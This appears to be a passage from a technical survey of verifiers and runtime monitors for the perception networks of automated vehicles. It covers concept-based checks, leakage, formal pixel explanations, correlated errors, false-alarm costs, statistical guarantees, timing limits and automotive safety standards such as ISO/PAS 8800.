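A removal test hides the named feature and measures how much the output changes. Suppose the crop classifier gives the parked car a "wheel" score of 0.90. When an engineer blurs the wheel, the score falls by 0.55, to 0.35. Blurring a patch of the same size on the door instead lowers the score by only 0.05, to 0.85. Most of the first drop is therefore due to losing the wheel and not to image damage in general.

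The engineer also checks whether the class changes. If it is still "car", the verifier did not need the wheel, perhaps because the windows and doors were enough. If the class changes while the "wheel" score stays the same, the decision depended on the hidden area in a way the score does not capture. Setting the score to zero by hand is a weaker test because it shows only whether the decision used the score.

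To test the perception network, the engineer has to run the detector itself on the altered camera image. If its confidence in the parked car falls from 0.94 to 0.40, the wheels mattered. If it stays at 0.94, the wheels were not necessary, but the detector may still have used them. A detector that responds to either the wheels or the shadow under the car will keep its box when only the wheels disappear.

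The result also depends on how the engineer hides the part. Keser's classifier works on edge images, so if a grey rectangle covered a wheel, the classifier would receive the rectangle's outline instead. Blurring adds weaker edges, but a car with one blurred patch is still unlike most training photographs. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) avoids such tests because they can introduce artefacts.

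*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mask with an image generator. Its system encodes a skin photograph or chest X-ray as a list of numbers from which the generator can rebuild the image, and predicts medical concepts from the same numbers. It then shifts the numbers to strengthen or weaken one concept, generates the altered image and compares it with the unaltered reconstruction. A small shift may change too little to locate the concept, and a large one also changes features that tend to occur with it, so the system tries a range of shifts and keeps the pixels that the comparison marks for at least five of them.

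The edited images look more natural than masked ones, but Fang and colleagues support their claim of better localisation only with example pictures. Their concept model also depends on the generator's numbers, so engineers can't apply the method to a finished detector without changing it.

### Scores that ignore the part they name

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* applies a removal test to the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used to test the first concept bottleneck models. For each concept a model should detect, the test blurs the relevant part of the bird, such as the beak for "curved beak", and compares the effect with that of blurring a random area or an unrelated part.

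The audit covers two models. The first, a concept embedding model, has a score for each concept but identifies the species from longer lists of internal numbers. The second is restricted so that each score comes from a single patch 33 pixels wide. The models use different score scales, so the falls in score are comparable only within a column.

| Measure | Restricted model | Concept embedding model |
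|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fall when the named part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Fall beyond that for a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Fall beyond that for an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted species changes | 29.1% | 19.4% |

Blurring the named part hardly affects the embedding model's concept scores, but it changes the predicted species in about one case in five. Someone who checked only the scores would miss these changes.

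The restricted model's scores depend on the image, but often on the wrong part of it. On average, blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for those parts' concepts by only 0.135. The training labels are a likely cause, because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even for parts that are out of view. The model can therefore get the "wing" label right by recognising the species from its head.

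Labels for individual photographs weakened this shortcut. The share of body concepts whose score peaked near the body rose from 18% to 46%, although leg concepts reached only 4%. Broden labels the parts in each photograph separately, so Keser's classifier should be less prone to the shortcut, at least before tuning.

Alshami and colleagues tested six concept models on the bird photographs and on two other collections with labelled object parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. They made a heat map of the pixels that influenced each concept score and calculated the share of the heat that fell inside the labelled part. With Grad-CAM, a common method for making such maps, the share was 26% to 40% for birds, 11% to 17% for PartImageNet and 6% to 7% for Pascal-Part. Yet most of the models predicted the concepts with at least 95% accuracy.

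These figures are only a rough measure of grounding. Another version of Grad-CAM gave 53% to 68% for the same bird models, and coarse heat maps spill over the edges of small parts. A test with generated images avoids this problem. It replaces one attribute of a bird with another, producing a combination the models have not learned. The models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and recognised that the old one was missing in 50% to 61%. Alshami and colleagues conclude that the models tend to memorise which attributes belong to each species.

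### Accuracy that the names cannot explain

Leakage is information that a concept score carries beyond the concept's name. For example, suppose a model gives cars a "wheel" score of 0.95 and bicycles 0.85. Both scores mean "there is a wheel", but the final classifier can use the difference to tell the two classes apart. A reader who sees "wheel" in the explanation can't tell whether the classifier used that difference.

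One way to detect leakage is to calculate how well the true concepts can predict the class. In the bird audit, the best classifier trained on people's concept labels for each photograph identified the species in 37.5% of cases, while concept models commonly exceed 70%. The labels are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but the gap needs an explanation.

The gap is larger on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concepts reached about 12% class accuracy, while three models with graded concept scores reached 71% to 75%. Those three models had a concept accuracy of 98% or 99%, so an engineer could not tell from concept accuracy that most of the class information came from elsewhere. Three models that reduce each concept to yes or no showed almost no leakage, but their class accuracy was only 9% or 10%.

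Information can get past the concepts by bypassing their scores, or by being carried in the scores without being expressed by their names. The bird audit separates these by training a simple classifier on the scores alone. With labels for individual photographs, the embedding model identified 67.5% of species, but the simple classifier identified only 52.2% from that model's scores, so some of the information had bypassed them. For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the figures were 58.2% and 57.2%, so nearly all of its information was in the scores, including whatever their names did not express.

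The audit also varied the design to find where the information enters. When each score could draw on the whole image, the scores alone predicted species with 72% accuracy. This fell to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% with the whole image to 90.4% and 76.2% with the smaller patches. Adding the class loss to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The audit did not test every combination of design choices, so it can't assign an exact share of the leakage to each choice.

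Keser's classifier has both main sources of leakage, because it processes the whole crop and learned the parts and classes jointly. Before tuning, hidden information would have helped it little, since a wheel or an arm is almost enough to tell whether a crop shows a car or a person. Tuning on badly placed boxes made such information more useful.

Leakage isn't always harmful, because an incomplete list of concepts may leave out information needed for good predictions, and the audit allows for this. A verifier that uses this information can still raise correct alarms, but its named parts then only partly explain why it raised them.

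### Concepts learned from other pictures

The models in the bird audit learned their concepts from labelled photographs of birds. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model instead extracts concepts from a trained network's activations, as Schwalbe's body-part probes do, and often learns them from a separate image dataset. A classifier then predicts the class from the concept scores.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random mixtures of activations. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, classification with random concepts was almost as accurate as with the same number of meaningful ones. This is possible because enough random mixtures preserve the original information. For example, if two activations are 3 and 5, one mixture might be twice the first plus the second (11) and another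 the first minus the second (−2). A classifier can recover the original activations from these mixtures, even though neither mixture has a meaning.

They then used artificial images of objects with a known colour, shape and texture, such as a red striped square. For each set of concepts, they compared two final classifiers. One learned from the concept scores, while the other applied the correct rule to them, for example that an object scored as red, striped and square is a red striped square. If a score does not measure the concept it is named after, the correct rule fails. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

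| How the model learned the concepts | Concepts | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Visually different images, true labels | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Same kind of images, a quarter of labels randomly wrong | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Same kind of images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Same kind of images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

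The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, even with concepts from Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt. With those concepts, the correct rule was barely better than guessing among the 36 classes. The concept accuracy of 85% doesn't reflect this failure, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image and Grounding DINO often failed to detect those that were present.

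Random labelling errors did little harm because they largely cancelled out in training, but CLIP and Grounding DINO made systematic errors. For instance, a labelling model that reports a boat whenever it detects water will train the concept model to treat water as part of "boat".

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check for concepts that are learned from one set of images and used on another, which needs no concept labels for the new images. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and they trust the concepts less when the sets are easier to distinguish. In their tests, this measure had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual increase in concept errors. Engineers could use it to compare Broden's photographs with crops from a car's camera, on which Keser and colleagues did not measure part accuracy.

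Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept score faithful if it recovers the named concept in the new images. In the wheel example, this tests whether the images contain a wheel, but not whether the network relied on it.

### Parts that models report after their removal

Language models can also name a part that is not in the image. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from each of a set of photographs of ordinary objects, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the tail fin of an aircraft, which gave 452 pairs of original and edited images. They then asked each model whether that part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

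Luo and colleagues queried nine current models in October 2026. The models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the original images, but for only 39.6% (MiMo v2.6 Pro) to 70.1% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the edited ones. All nine failed on 73 of the edited images. Three people who did not know which images had been edited also answered, and 98% of their answers on the edited images were correct. This figure somewhat favours people, because their answers also determined which images Luo and colleagues edited again before release.

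When five of the models had to list every part they could see, they still included the removed part in 20% to 49% of cases, so a leading question alone does not explain the error. Knowledge of what an object normally has seems to override what is in the picture. A language model that verifies a "bicycle" detection could therefore cite a front wheel that isn't there.

A second source of evidence corrected only some of the models' errors. Luo and colleagues gave the models an accurate simulated detector report stating that the part was "not detected". When the report came before the question, the average share of correct answers rose from 51% to 58%. When it came after a first answer, with a request to reconsider, the share rose to 66%, but 44% to 85% of the initial errors remained, depending on the model.

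Real detectors would have given worse reports. OWLv2, which searches an image for any object or part named in words, reported the part in 86% of the original images and still in 74% of the edited ones. Two other detectors were even worse at telling the original images from the edited ones.

### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

Luo and colleagues also examined the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. A simple probe distinguished edited from original images with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 in almost every layer. The model's own answers were less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.82 when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it recognised only 29% of the removed parts. Its answers apparently did not always reflect the information in its activations.

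To test which information affected the answer, the researchers changed the activations while the model was running. A probe's weights define a direction, a particular combination of increases and decreases in the activations, and they added this to the model's activations. Adding the direction in a middle layer made the model answer "not visible" more often when it answered immediately. Adding it in a later layer had little effect on immediate answers and none on answers given after reasoning, even though this direction separated edited from original images with an AUROC of 0.90.

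A different direction in that later layer, the average difference between the activations for edited and original images, did affect the reasoned answers. The share of "not visible" answers rose from 28% to 65% for edited images, but also from 3% to 22% for originals. A probe can therefore decode information accurately along a direction that has no influence on the model's output, even when another direction in the same layer strongly affects it.

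The same test would also work for Schwalbe's body-part probes. An engineer could weaken the "arm" direction in the detector's activations and check whether its confidence in a person falls. Random directions of the same size would serve as controls, like the patch on the door. Only the layers after the change would need to rerun, so the test would take less computation than a full run of the detector.

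Luo and colleagues warn that their probe may have detected traces left by generative editing instead of missing parts. A generative editor had altered 64% of the images, and a probe that read a region far from the removed part separated the images as well as one that read the region where the part had been, with an AUROC of 0.73 for both. Any removal test can have this problem, since a network may react to the edit and not to the missing part. Control edits elsewhere in the image help to reveal it.

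### Pixels that guarantee an output

A removal test tries only a few changes, so it can miss one that would give a different result. A formal explanation is stricter because it covers every change within a stated limit. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a tool that looks for a set of pixels that, if kept fixed, guarantee the network's output within that limit.

Let x be the image and f the network. The tool divides the pixels into an explanation, A, and the remaining pixels, B. A is a robust explanation if, for every altered image x′:

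if x′ equals x on A, and each pixel in B changes by at most ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

For a network that outputs a number instead of a class, the output may change by at most a chosen amount, δ. A robust explanation is "optimal" if moving any pixel from A to B would break the guarantee.

VeriX starts with sets A and B empty and processes one pixel at a time. It allows that pixel and all those already in B to vary by up to ε and keeps the rest fixed. A solver then either proves that the output cannot change or finds an image for which it does. If the solver finds a proof, VeriX adds the pixel to B. Otherwise, VeriX adds it to A, and the image shows how a change involving that pixel could alter the output.

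Suppose a tiny network has four pixels as input, each with a brightness of 0.5. It multiplies them by 5, 4, 1 and 1, adds the results and outputs "wheel" if the sum is above 4.95. The sum is 5.5, which leaves a margin of 0.55. With ε = 0.1, pixel 1 can lower the sum by up to 0.5, pixel 2 by 0.4, and pixels 3 and 4 by 0.1 each. VeriX begins with the pixels that affect the output least:

| Pixel under test | Pixels that may vary | Largest fall in the sum | Result |
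|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.1 | Output guaranteed, so 4 joins B |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 0.2 | Output guaranteed, so 3 joins B |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.6 | Output can change, so 2 joins A |
| 1 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.7 | Output can change, so 1 joins A |

The explanation consists of pixels 1 and 2. If the tool had started with pixel 1, the fall of 0.5 would have been within the margin, and pixel 1 would have joined B. Adding any other pixel to B would then have exceeded the margin, so the explanation would have been pixels 2, 3 and 4. Both explanations are optimal under the definition, although the second leaves out the pixel with the greatest influence. A pixel in B can therefore still influence the network's decision.

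In this example, addition is enough to find the largest fall. A real network has many non-linear steps, and the time a solver needs can grow exponentially with their number.

### Digits, road signs and a taxiing aircraft

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on small networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. They compared it with Anchors, an earlier method that divides an image into segments and selects those that seem sufficient for the output.

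| Images | Method | Average explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 5% | VeriX | 181 pixels | 175 s |
| Digits | VeriX, random pixel order | 294 pixels | 157 s |
| Digits | Anchors | 495 pixels | 13 s |
| Signs, ε = 0.5% | VeriX | 357 pixels | 854 s |
| Signs | VeriX, random pixel order | 384 pixels | 814 s |
| Signs | Anchors | 558 pixels | 26 s |

For a handwritten "2", the explanation included parts of the white stroke but also black background pixels. If those background pixels turned white, the network might output "0" or "3". For traffic signs, the pixels in the explanation were mostly within the sign, such as on the arrow of a "keep right" sign. For signs with dark symbols, the white area around the symbol mattered. An explanation that listed only visible parts would omit the evidence provided by the absence of a stroke or symbol.

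The aircraft network estimates how far a taxiing plane is from the centreline, using a 27-by-54-pixel greyscale image from a camera on the right wing. The explanations of its estimates mostly covered the centreline and a more distant line. In some images they also included empty tarmac at the bottom centre, probably because a line there would change the estimate.

The explanation depends strongly on ε. For one image of a "0", an ε of 1% made every pixel irrelevant and left the explanation empty, because no change within that limit could alter the output. A large ε can put most of the image into the explanation.

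Wu and colleagues also report that all VeriX explanations were robust, while only 15% of the Anchors explanations for signs held when each was tested with 1,000 changes. The comparison is uneven because they tested Anchors by overlaying other images, whereas the VeriX proof for signs covers changes of at most 0.5% per pixel. In one case, replacing the background around an Anchors explanation changed the network's prediction from "keep right" to "yield" with 99.92% confidence, but the VeriX guarantee would not cover a change that large either.

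### Larger networks

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that reduces the solver's work. It tests large groups of pixels together and halves a group when it can't prove that the output stays the same. Once a proof fails for a single pixel, it processes the remaining pixels one by one, since further large groups are unlikely to pass. It also reuses parts of earlier proofs. To find an image that changes the output, it starts from the closest attempt in the previous query and varies only the new pixel.

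The table shows each method's average time per image. All three methods use the same solver. An activation here is a unit that applies a non-linear step, so networks with more activations are generally harder to analyse.

| Activations | Images | One pixel at a time | Halving throughout | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Signs | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | Signs | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 24,600 | Digits | 1,165 s | 1,027 s | 613 s |
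| 230,000 | Digits | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 4,447 s |

FaVeX's advertised speed-up of up to 16 times is over the halving method on the network with 100 activations. On the largest network, it was only about twice as fast, averaging 74 minutes for a digit and 109 minutes for a small colour photograph over three images each.

The two larger networks also required a looser definition of an explanation. A solver often runs out of time before finding either a proof or a counterexample for a pixel. Under the usual definition, that pixel then joins the explanation and stays fixed. De Palma and colleagues instead mark it as unknown and let it vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. With the usual definition, the largest network took about four hours per digit, and the solver found no counterexamples. With the looser definition, the solver found counterexamples for an average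 of 207 pixels and left 249 unknown. Together these pixels make up 58% of the image, so the guarantee does little to identify which part of a digit matters most. The 207 pixels are more informative, and in one example they showed a recognisable change from one digit to another.

Such proofs are still far from practical for a street detector. EfficientDet's input has 409,600 pixels, compared with 784 for a digit image. Even if each pixel took no longer than in FaVeX's largest digit network, one explanation would take about 27 days. That digit network was also specially trained to make the proofs easier, and ordinary detectors are not trained this way.

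### Large changes or guaranteed ones

A removal test for ten parts, with two control patches for each, needs 31 runs of the network, including one on the unaltered image. The test can make a change that matters on the road, such as removing a wheel completely. But it covers only the edits someone tries, and an unnatural edit can produce a misleading result.

A proof covers infinitely many images, but all of them are close to the original. Changing each pixel's brightness by 5% does not remove a wheel, so the proof does not show whether the detector would still report a car without one. The explanation is also a set of unlabeled pixels, so if it covers most of a wheel and part of the road, a person has to decide whether "because it has wheels" is a fair description.

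Proofs are more promising for the small final classifier in Keser's verifier, which takes only ten part scores as input. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, setting ε to 1 covers every value they can take, and the method needs at most ten queries. A solver might prove that the "wheel" and "window" scores guarantee the answer "car" whatever the other eight scores are. Engineers would still need removal tests to find out whether the "wheel" score responds to wheels.

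## Which errors the verifiers catch and which they miss

Even a perfectly faithful justification is useless for an error that the verifier doesn't flag. The evidence available to the verifier largely determines which errors it can flag.

| Design | Access to the network | Extra sensors or data | Errors targeted | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept classifier for crops | Black-box | None | False positives | Named parts |
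| Body-part probes | White-box | None | Missed people, or false positives if the rule is reversed | Body parts and their pixels |
| LiDAR and car shapes | Black-box | LiDAR | False positives (cars only) | Measurements, such as a gap under a box |
| Fuzzy rules for weather and light | Black-box | Weather, scene and time of day | Images in which a miss is likely | Rule about conditions |
| Common-sense monitors | Black-box | LiDAR and control signals | Unreasonable outputs, conflicts between subsystems | Facts and rules |
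| Text from driving models, checked for consistency | Black-box | Road map in the best version | Text that contradicts the path | Mismatch between text and path |

Missed objects are especially dangerous because, as Yatbaz and colleagues point out, the planner gets no sign that anything is missing. The concept classifier and the LiDAR check cannot catch these errors because they need a reported box to examine. The body-part probes can reveal a missed person, and so can the common-sense design, through its separate LiDAR monitor. Catching both errors in the street scene with the billboard would probably take two designs, such as the LiDAR check for the photograph and the probes for the pedestrian.

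Some errors could pass all six. If the detector failed to report a tree lying across the road, there would be no box to check and no body part to find. The common-sense rules treat only moving objects as threats. A driving model that also missed the tree would generate text that matched its path. The fuzzy rules would raise an alarm only if the weather or light were bad.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar images might flag the tree. Dario and colleagues distinguish this kind of monitor from two others, one that checks operating conditions and one that predicts the failures of a particular network. They consider the three kinds complementary because a network can handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one.

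### Errors that both models make

Suppose a detector makes errors on 100 of 10,000 objects. If its verifier misses 10% of errors, regardless of their cause, 10 errors go undetected. If the verifier instead misses 60% because both models learned from similar data, 60 go undetected. A test with artificial errors, such as Gilpin's scrambled labels, might not reveal this difference, because it does not reproduce the errors that the detector really makes.

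*Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) reports results from which such an overlap can be calculated. The system it describes finds the object named in a request, such as "the person not wearing a helmet". A frozen detector supplies 300 candidate boxes per image, and a frozen vision-language model processes the image and the request. A small trained selector uses the vision-language model's activations to choose a box. For comparison, the researchers also had the vision-language model generate box coordinates directly, and took the candidate that overlapped the generated box most.

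On RefCOCOg, a standard set of photographs, the candidates included a correct box for nearly every request. The selector chose wrongly in 21.3% of cases and the language model in 13.3%. Both were wrong in 7.8% of cases, compared with the 2.8% expected if their errors were independent. When the language model was wrong, the selector was also wrong 59% of the time. The two methods share a language model and a set of candidates, and some requests are probably hard for any model. When the two methods' boxes agreed, they were wrong in 6.4% of cases.

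The system also has a verifier, which decides whether the requested object is in the image. It gives no justification for its decisions. It also does not check the selector's choice, because it was trained to accept any request whose object is in the image, even if the chosen box is wrong. Ma and colleagues trained it to reject requests taken from other images. They then tested it with the language model's boxes on a set in which 30% of requests came from other images. The combination gave a correct box or a correct refusal in 88.8% of cases, compared with 84.1% when the language model's own yes/no answer decided whether to refuse.

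The verifier did worse than that yes/no answer on other kinds of absent object. The table shows error rates in per cent.

| Test | Error | Verifier | Language model's yes/no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another object of the same category is present | Accepts an absent object | 13 | 9 |
| Description with an altered attribute | Accepts an absent object | 62–67 | 9–13 |
| POPE, hardest questions about object types | Accepts an absent object | 14.0 | 4.9 |
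| POPE, hardest questions about object types | Rejects a present object | 33.4 | 22.3 |

A simple probe of the language model's activations worked as well as the verifier, but the chosen image region alone did not. The verifier therefore mostly extracted information the language model already had. Its training on swapped requests did not generalize to subtler errors.

### What makes a checker independent

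A second sensor can provide evidence that the first one lacks, but the two can still fail together because distant and hidden cars are hard for both to detect. In the nuScenes results of Cao and colleagues, the camera detector missed about 43% of labelled cars and the LiDAR detector about 28%. If these errors were independent, both detectors would miss about 12% of the cars, but both missed about 23%.

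Training data are another common source of shared errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that researchers often train a monitor on the same labelled data as the network it monitors. If those data contain no pedestrians in long black coats, both models may fail to recognise one. Ma and colleagues' selectors were trained only on objects in 80 common categories. On images mostly of other categories, they were wrong in 72% to 81% of cases, although the candidates included a correct box for 89% of the objects. Changing the selector's architecture made little difference. Training one selector on half of the unfamiliar objects raised its accuracy on the other half from 24% to 47%.

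Giving the verifier a different architecture may therefore add little on its own. Training it to detect something else seems to help more. For example, Schwaiger and colleagues' body-part detector caught far more misses than a second person detector did.

A verifier that reads the network's activations can also benefit from other sources of knowledge. If the activations contain no information about an arm, no probe can recover it. The monitor of Zimmermann and colleagues also uses a general-purpose vision model, so it can detect failures in which the activations alone look normal. Physical rules depend even less on the detector's training, since the height of a box above the road does not depend on what the detector has learned about cars. The 2022 LiDAR verifier has this independence except in its outline check, which relies on a neural network.

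Dario and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors often rely on redundant measurements, but that computer vision has no simple alternative to neural networks. Engineers can therefore rarely assume that the verifier and the perception network fail independently, and have to measure how often both fail on the same object.

### The burden of false alarms

A verifier that checks ten objects per frame, at ten frames a second, makes 360,000 checks an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the rate would have to be about 0.0003%.

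Requiring an alarm in two consecutive frames would reduce 360 false alarms to about one every three hours if errors in successive frames were independent, but they usually are not. A poster that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. The 360 alarms may therefore come from far fewer objects, but a car that braked for each of those objects would still be unusable.

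A verifier could also give a third verdict for doubtful cases, as *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) proposed. Its white-box monitor records separate activation ranges for a classifier's correct and wrong decisions. Suppose one activation lies between 0.1 and 0.6 when the classifier is correct and between 0.5 and 1.0 when it is wrong. The monitor accepts a decision with a value of 0.3, rejects one with 0.8 and marks one with 0.55 as uncertain. A car might slow down for an uncertain verdict and brake only for a rejection. If the ranges overlap widely, the monitor cannot reliably separate correct decisions from wrong ones.

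### Monitors compared with random alarms

Random alarms are a useful baseline because a monitor that raises enough alarms will catch some errors by luck. In the driving study by Salvi and colleagues, random alarms caught some hazardous misses, while the fuzzy monitor's safety gain was zero.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used simulated robot arms to test whether acting on alarms is worthwhile. A driving-style vision-language-action model had 220 steps to complete a task. An alarm ended the attempt, and the robot reset the scene and started again. The study assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt.

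One of their monitors raises an alarm when the arm has stopped moving for too long. Of 1,000 attempts with one model, about 137 would fail, and the monitor would catch about 121 of these. But its alarms came at step 133 on average, so each saved only 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because it discarded an attempt that would have succeeded. The monitor breaks even at this false-alarm rate:

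(121 × 0.09) / (863 × 1.24) ≈ 1.0%

The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so acting on the alarms did more harm than ignoring them. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would do more harm than good if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3% with the two models tested.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made 15 comparisons across several monitors and test sets. The monitors had a clearly lower cost than random alarms at the same rate in five comparisons, but they did not clearly improve on the cost of never intervening in any. Beating random alarms is also weak evidence, since a monitor whose scores the researchers had deliberately reversed beat them on all four test sets.

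Standard measures of detection and timing nevertheless favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 cases. Some of those measures were misleading because every failed attempt lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers used only the early part of each attempt, the movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

Replacing the reset after an alarm with a short scripted recovery reduced the monitors' extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but none was clearly worthwhile in the main tests. One monitor did lower the cost with a weakened model that failed in 34% of attempts.

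The break-even rates do not apply to cars. The calculation counts only resets and time, whereas an alarm in a car may prevent a death. This would justify more false alarms, but a needless emergency stop can also cause a collision. A calculation for cars would have to include the harm from both missed errors and needless stops.

### SafeX and several layers of monitoring

In SafeX, a conceptual framework by Kuznietsov and colleagues, every part of the driving system has its own monitor. An explainable monitoring system collects information from perception, planning and control, warns the user about their outputs and answers the user's questions. It would thus both check and explain decisions across the whole car.

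SafeX has two variants. In the first, all three parts are opaque neural networks. A concept bottleneck model checks pedestrian detections, a decision tree checks the planner, and heat maps provide further explanations. In the second, the parts are interpretable by design. For example, the planner searches a tree of possible manoeuvres, which engineers can inspect afterwards. Interpretable components could also serve as a fallback when a monitor rejects an opaque component's output.

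Kuznietsov and colleagues compare combining several methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If three monitors check the same output and each misses 40% of errors, 6.4% of errors pass all three when the misses are independent, but 40% pass when all three miss the same errors. False alarms also add up. In the earlier example, three monitors with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each could produce up to 1,080 false alarms an hour.

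SafeX is useful because it assigns existing methods to specific places in the car and specifies a recipient for each explanation. But it is still a design proposal, with no measurements to show how many errors the layers share or how a car should respond when monitors disagree.

### What a monitored system can claim

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* argues that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for such systems, partly because formal proofs do not scale to large networks. It recommends instead statistical guarantees about how often a system fails over an operational profile (the probability of each kind of input in use).

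The overall rate of missed errors depends strongly on the operating profile, including the share of objects that appear at night. Suppose the detector makes an error that the verifier misses for 0.05% of objects by day and 0.5% at night. If 10% of objects appear at night, the overall rate is 0.095%. If half of them do, it is 0.275%, although neither model has changed. A claim based on daytime tests would therefore not apply to a bus that runs at night.

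If engineers test the detector and verifier together, they don't have to assume that the two make errors independently. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of objects produce an undetected error, they need about 3,000 independent test objects with no such error. For a limit of one in a million, they need about three million. Multiple frames of the same parked car are not independent tests.

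A monitor can also attach a guarantee to a measurement. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) estimates safety-relevant quantities, such as distances, from camera images and uses conformal prediction to turn past estimation errors into a safety margin. In a simplified example, engineers run the monitor on 99 recorded drives with known distances and note its largest overestimate in each. The 95th smallest of these, say 1.2 m, becomes the margin. If the monitor then estimates that a pedestrian is 4.0 m away, it subtracts the margin and gives a lower bound of 2.8 m. Such bounds will hold throughout a new drive with a probability of at least 95%.

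The guarantee requires the recorded and new drives to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of conditions. It may fail if engineers calibrate the monitor in summer and use it in snow. The 95% is also an average, so the bounds could hold on 99% of daytime drives and far fewer night drives. Hoxha and colleagues found that their bounds held at the guaranteed rate on real driving data from Waymo. But a valid bound can be too cautious to be useful, for example if it guarantees only that a pedestrian 10 m away is at least 0.5 m away.

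### What the safety standards ask for

Two older standards form the basis for car safety. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither explicitly mentions deep neural networks. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) notes that ISO 26262 does require independent safety mechanisms with sufficient diagnostic coverage, which is roughly the share of faults a mechanism detects. A verifier that misses 60% of a detector's errors would have 40% coverage.

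The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) extended both standards to AI in December 2024 with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It applies to AI that performs a driving function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a trained verifier with a safety role needs its own safety argument. The document also covers safety measures during operation, data collection from cars in use and periodic review of the safety argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes run-time monitoring of AI behaviour in its safety life cycle.

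ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general pass mark for verifiers. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly, so each project must make its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises the document for assuming that engineers have already derived the AI component's error-rate targets from the vehicle's overall safety target. It argues that they have not done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

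*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* reports that ISO/PAS 8800 treats a lack of explainability as a weakness of neural networks. The recommended measures for such weaknesses include redundancy and robustness testing. A verifier's justifications could support a safety argument, especially if investigators can check them against recorded data, but the argument would still need evidence of how many errors the verifier catches.

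In April 2025, ISO published a broader specification, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), with an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. In February 2026, ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a new ISO 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts will set more detailed ones for machine learning.

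## Time and hardware limits on running alongside

An alarm only helps if it comes early enough for the car to act on it. If the verifier shares a computer with the perception network, each can slow the other down.

### How long a check may take

The checking time plus the reaction time must be shorter than the time left before harm. When a car has to brake for an object ahead, this gives:

checking time < (d − v²/2a) / v − detection time − brake delay

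d is the distance to the object, v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration, so v²/2a is the braking distance. Suppose the object is 30 m away, the detector takes 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.3 s to respond. The table shows the time left for checking on a dry road (a = 7 m/s²) and a wet one (a = 4 m/s²). The last column shows how many objects the LiDAR verifier of Vivekanandan and colleagues could check in that time, at its average of 680 ms each.

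| Speed | Road | Time left for checking | Objects checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Dry | 2.6 s | 3 |
| 30 km/h | Wet | 2.2 s | 3 |
| 50 km/h | Dry | 0.77 s | 1 |
| 50 km/h | Wet | 0.02 s | 0 |

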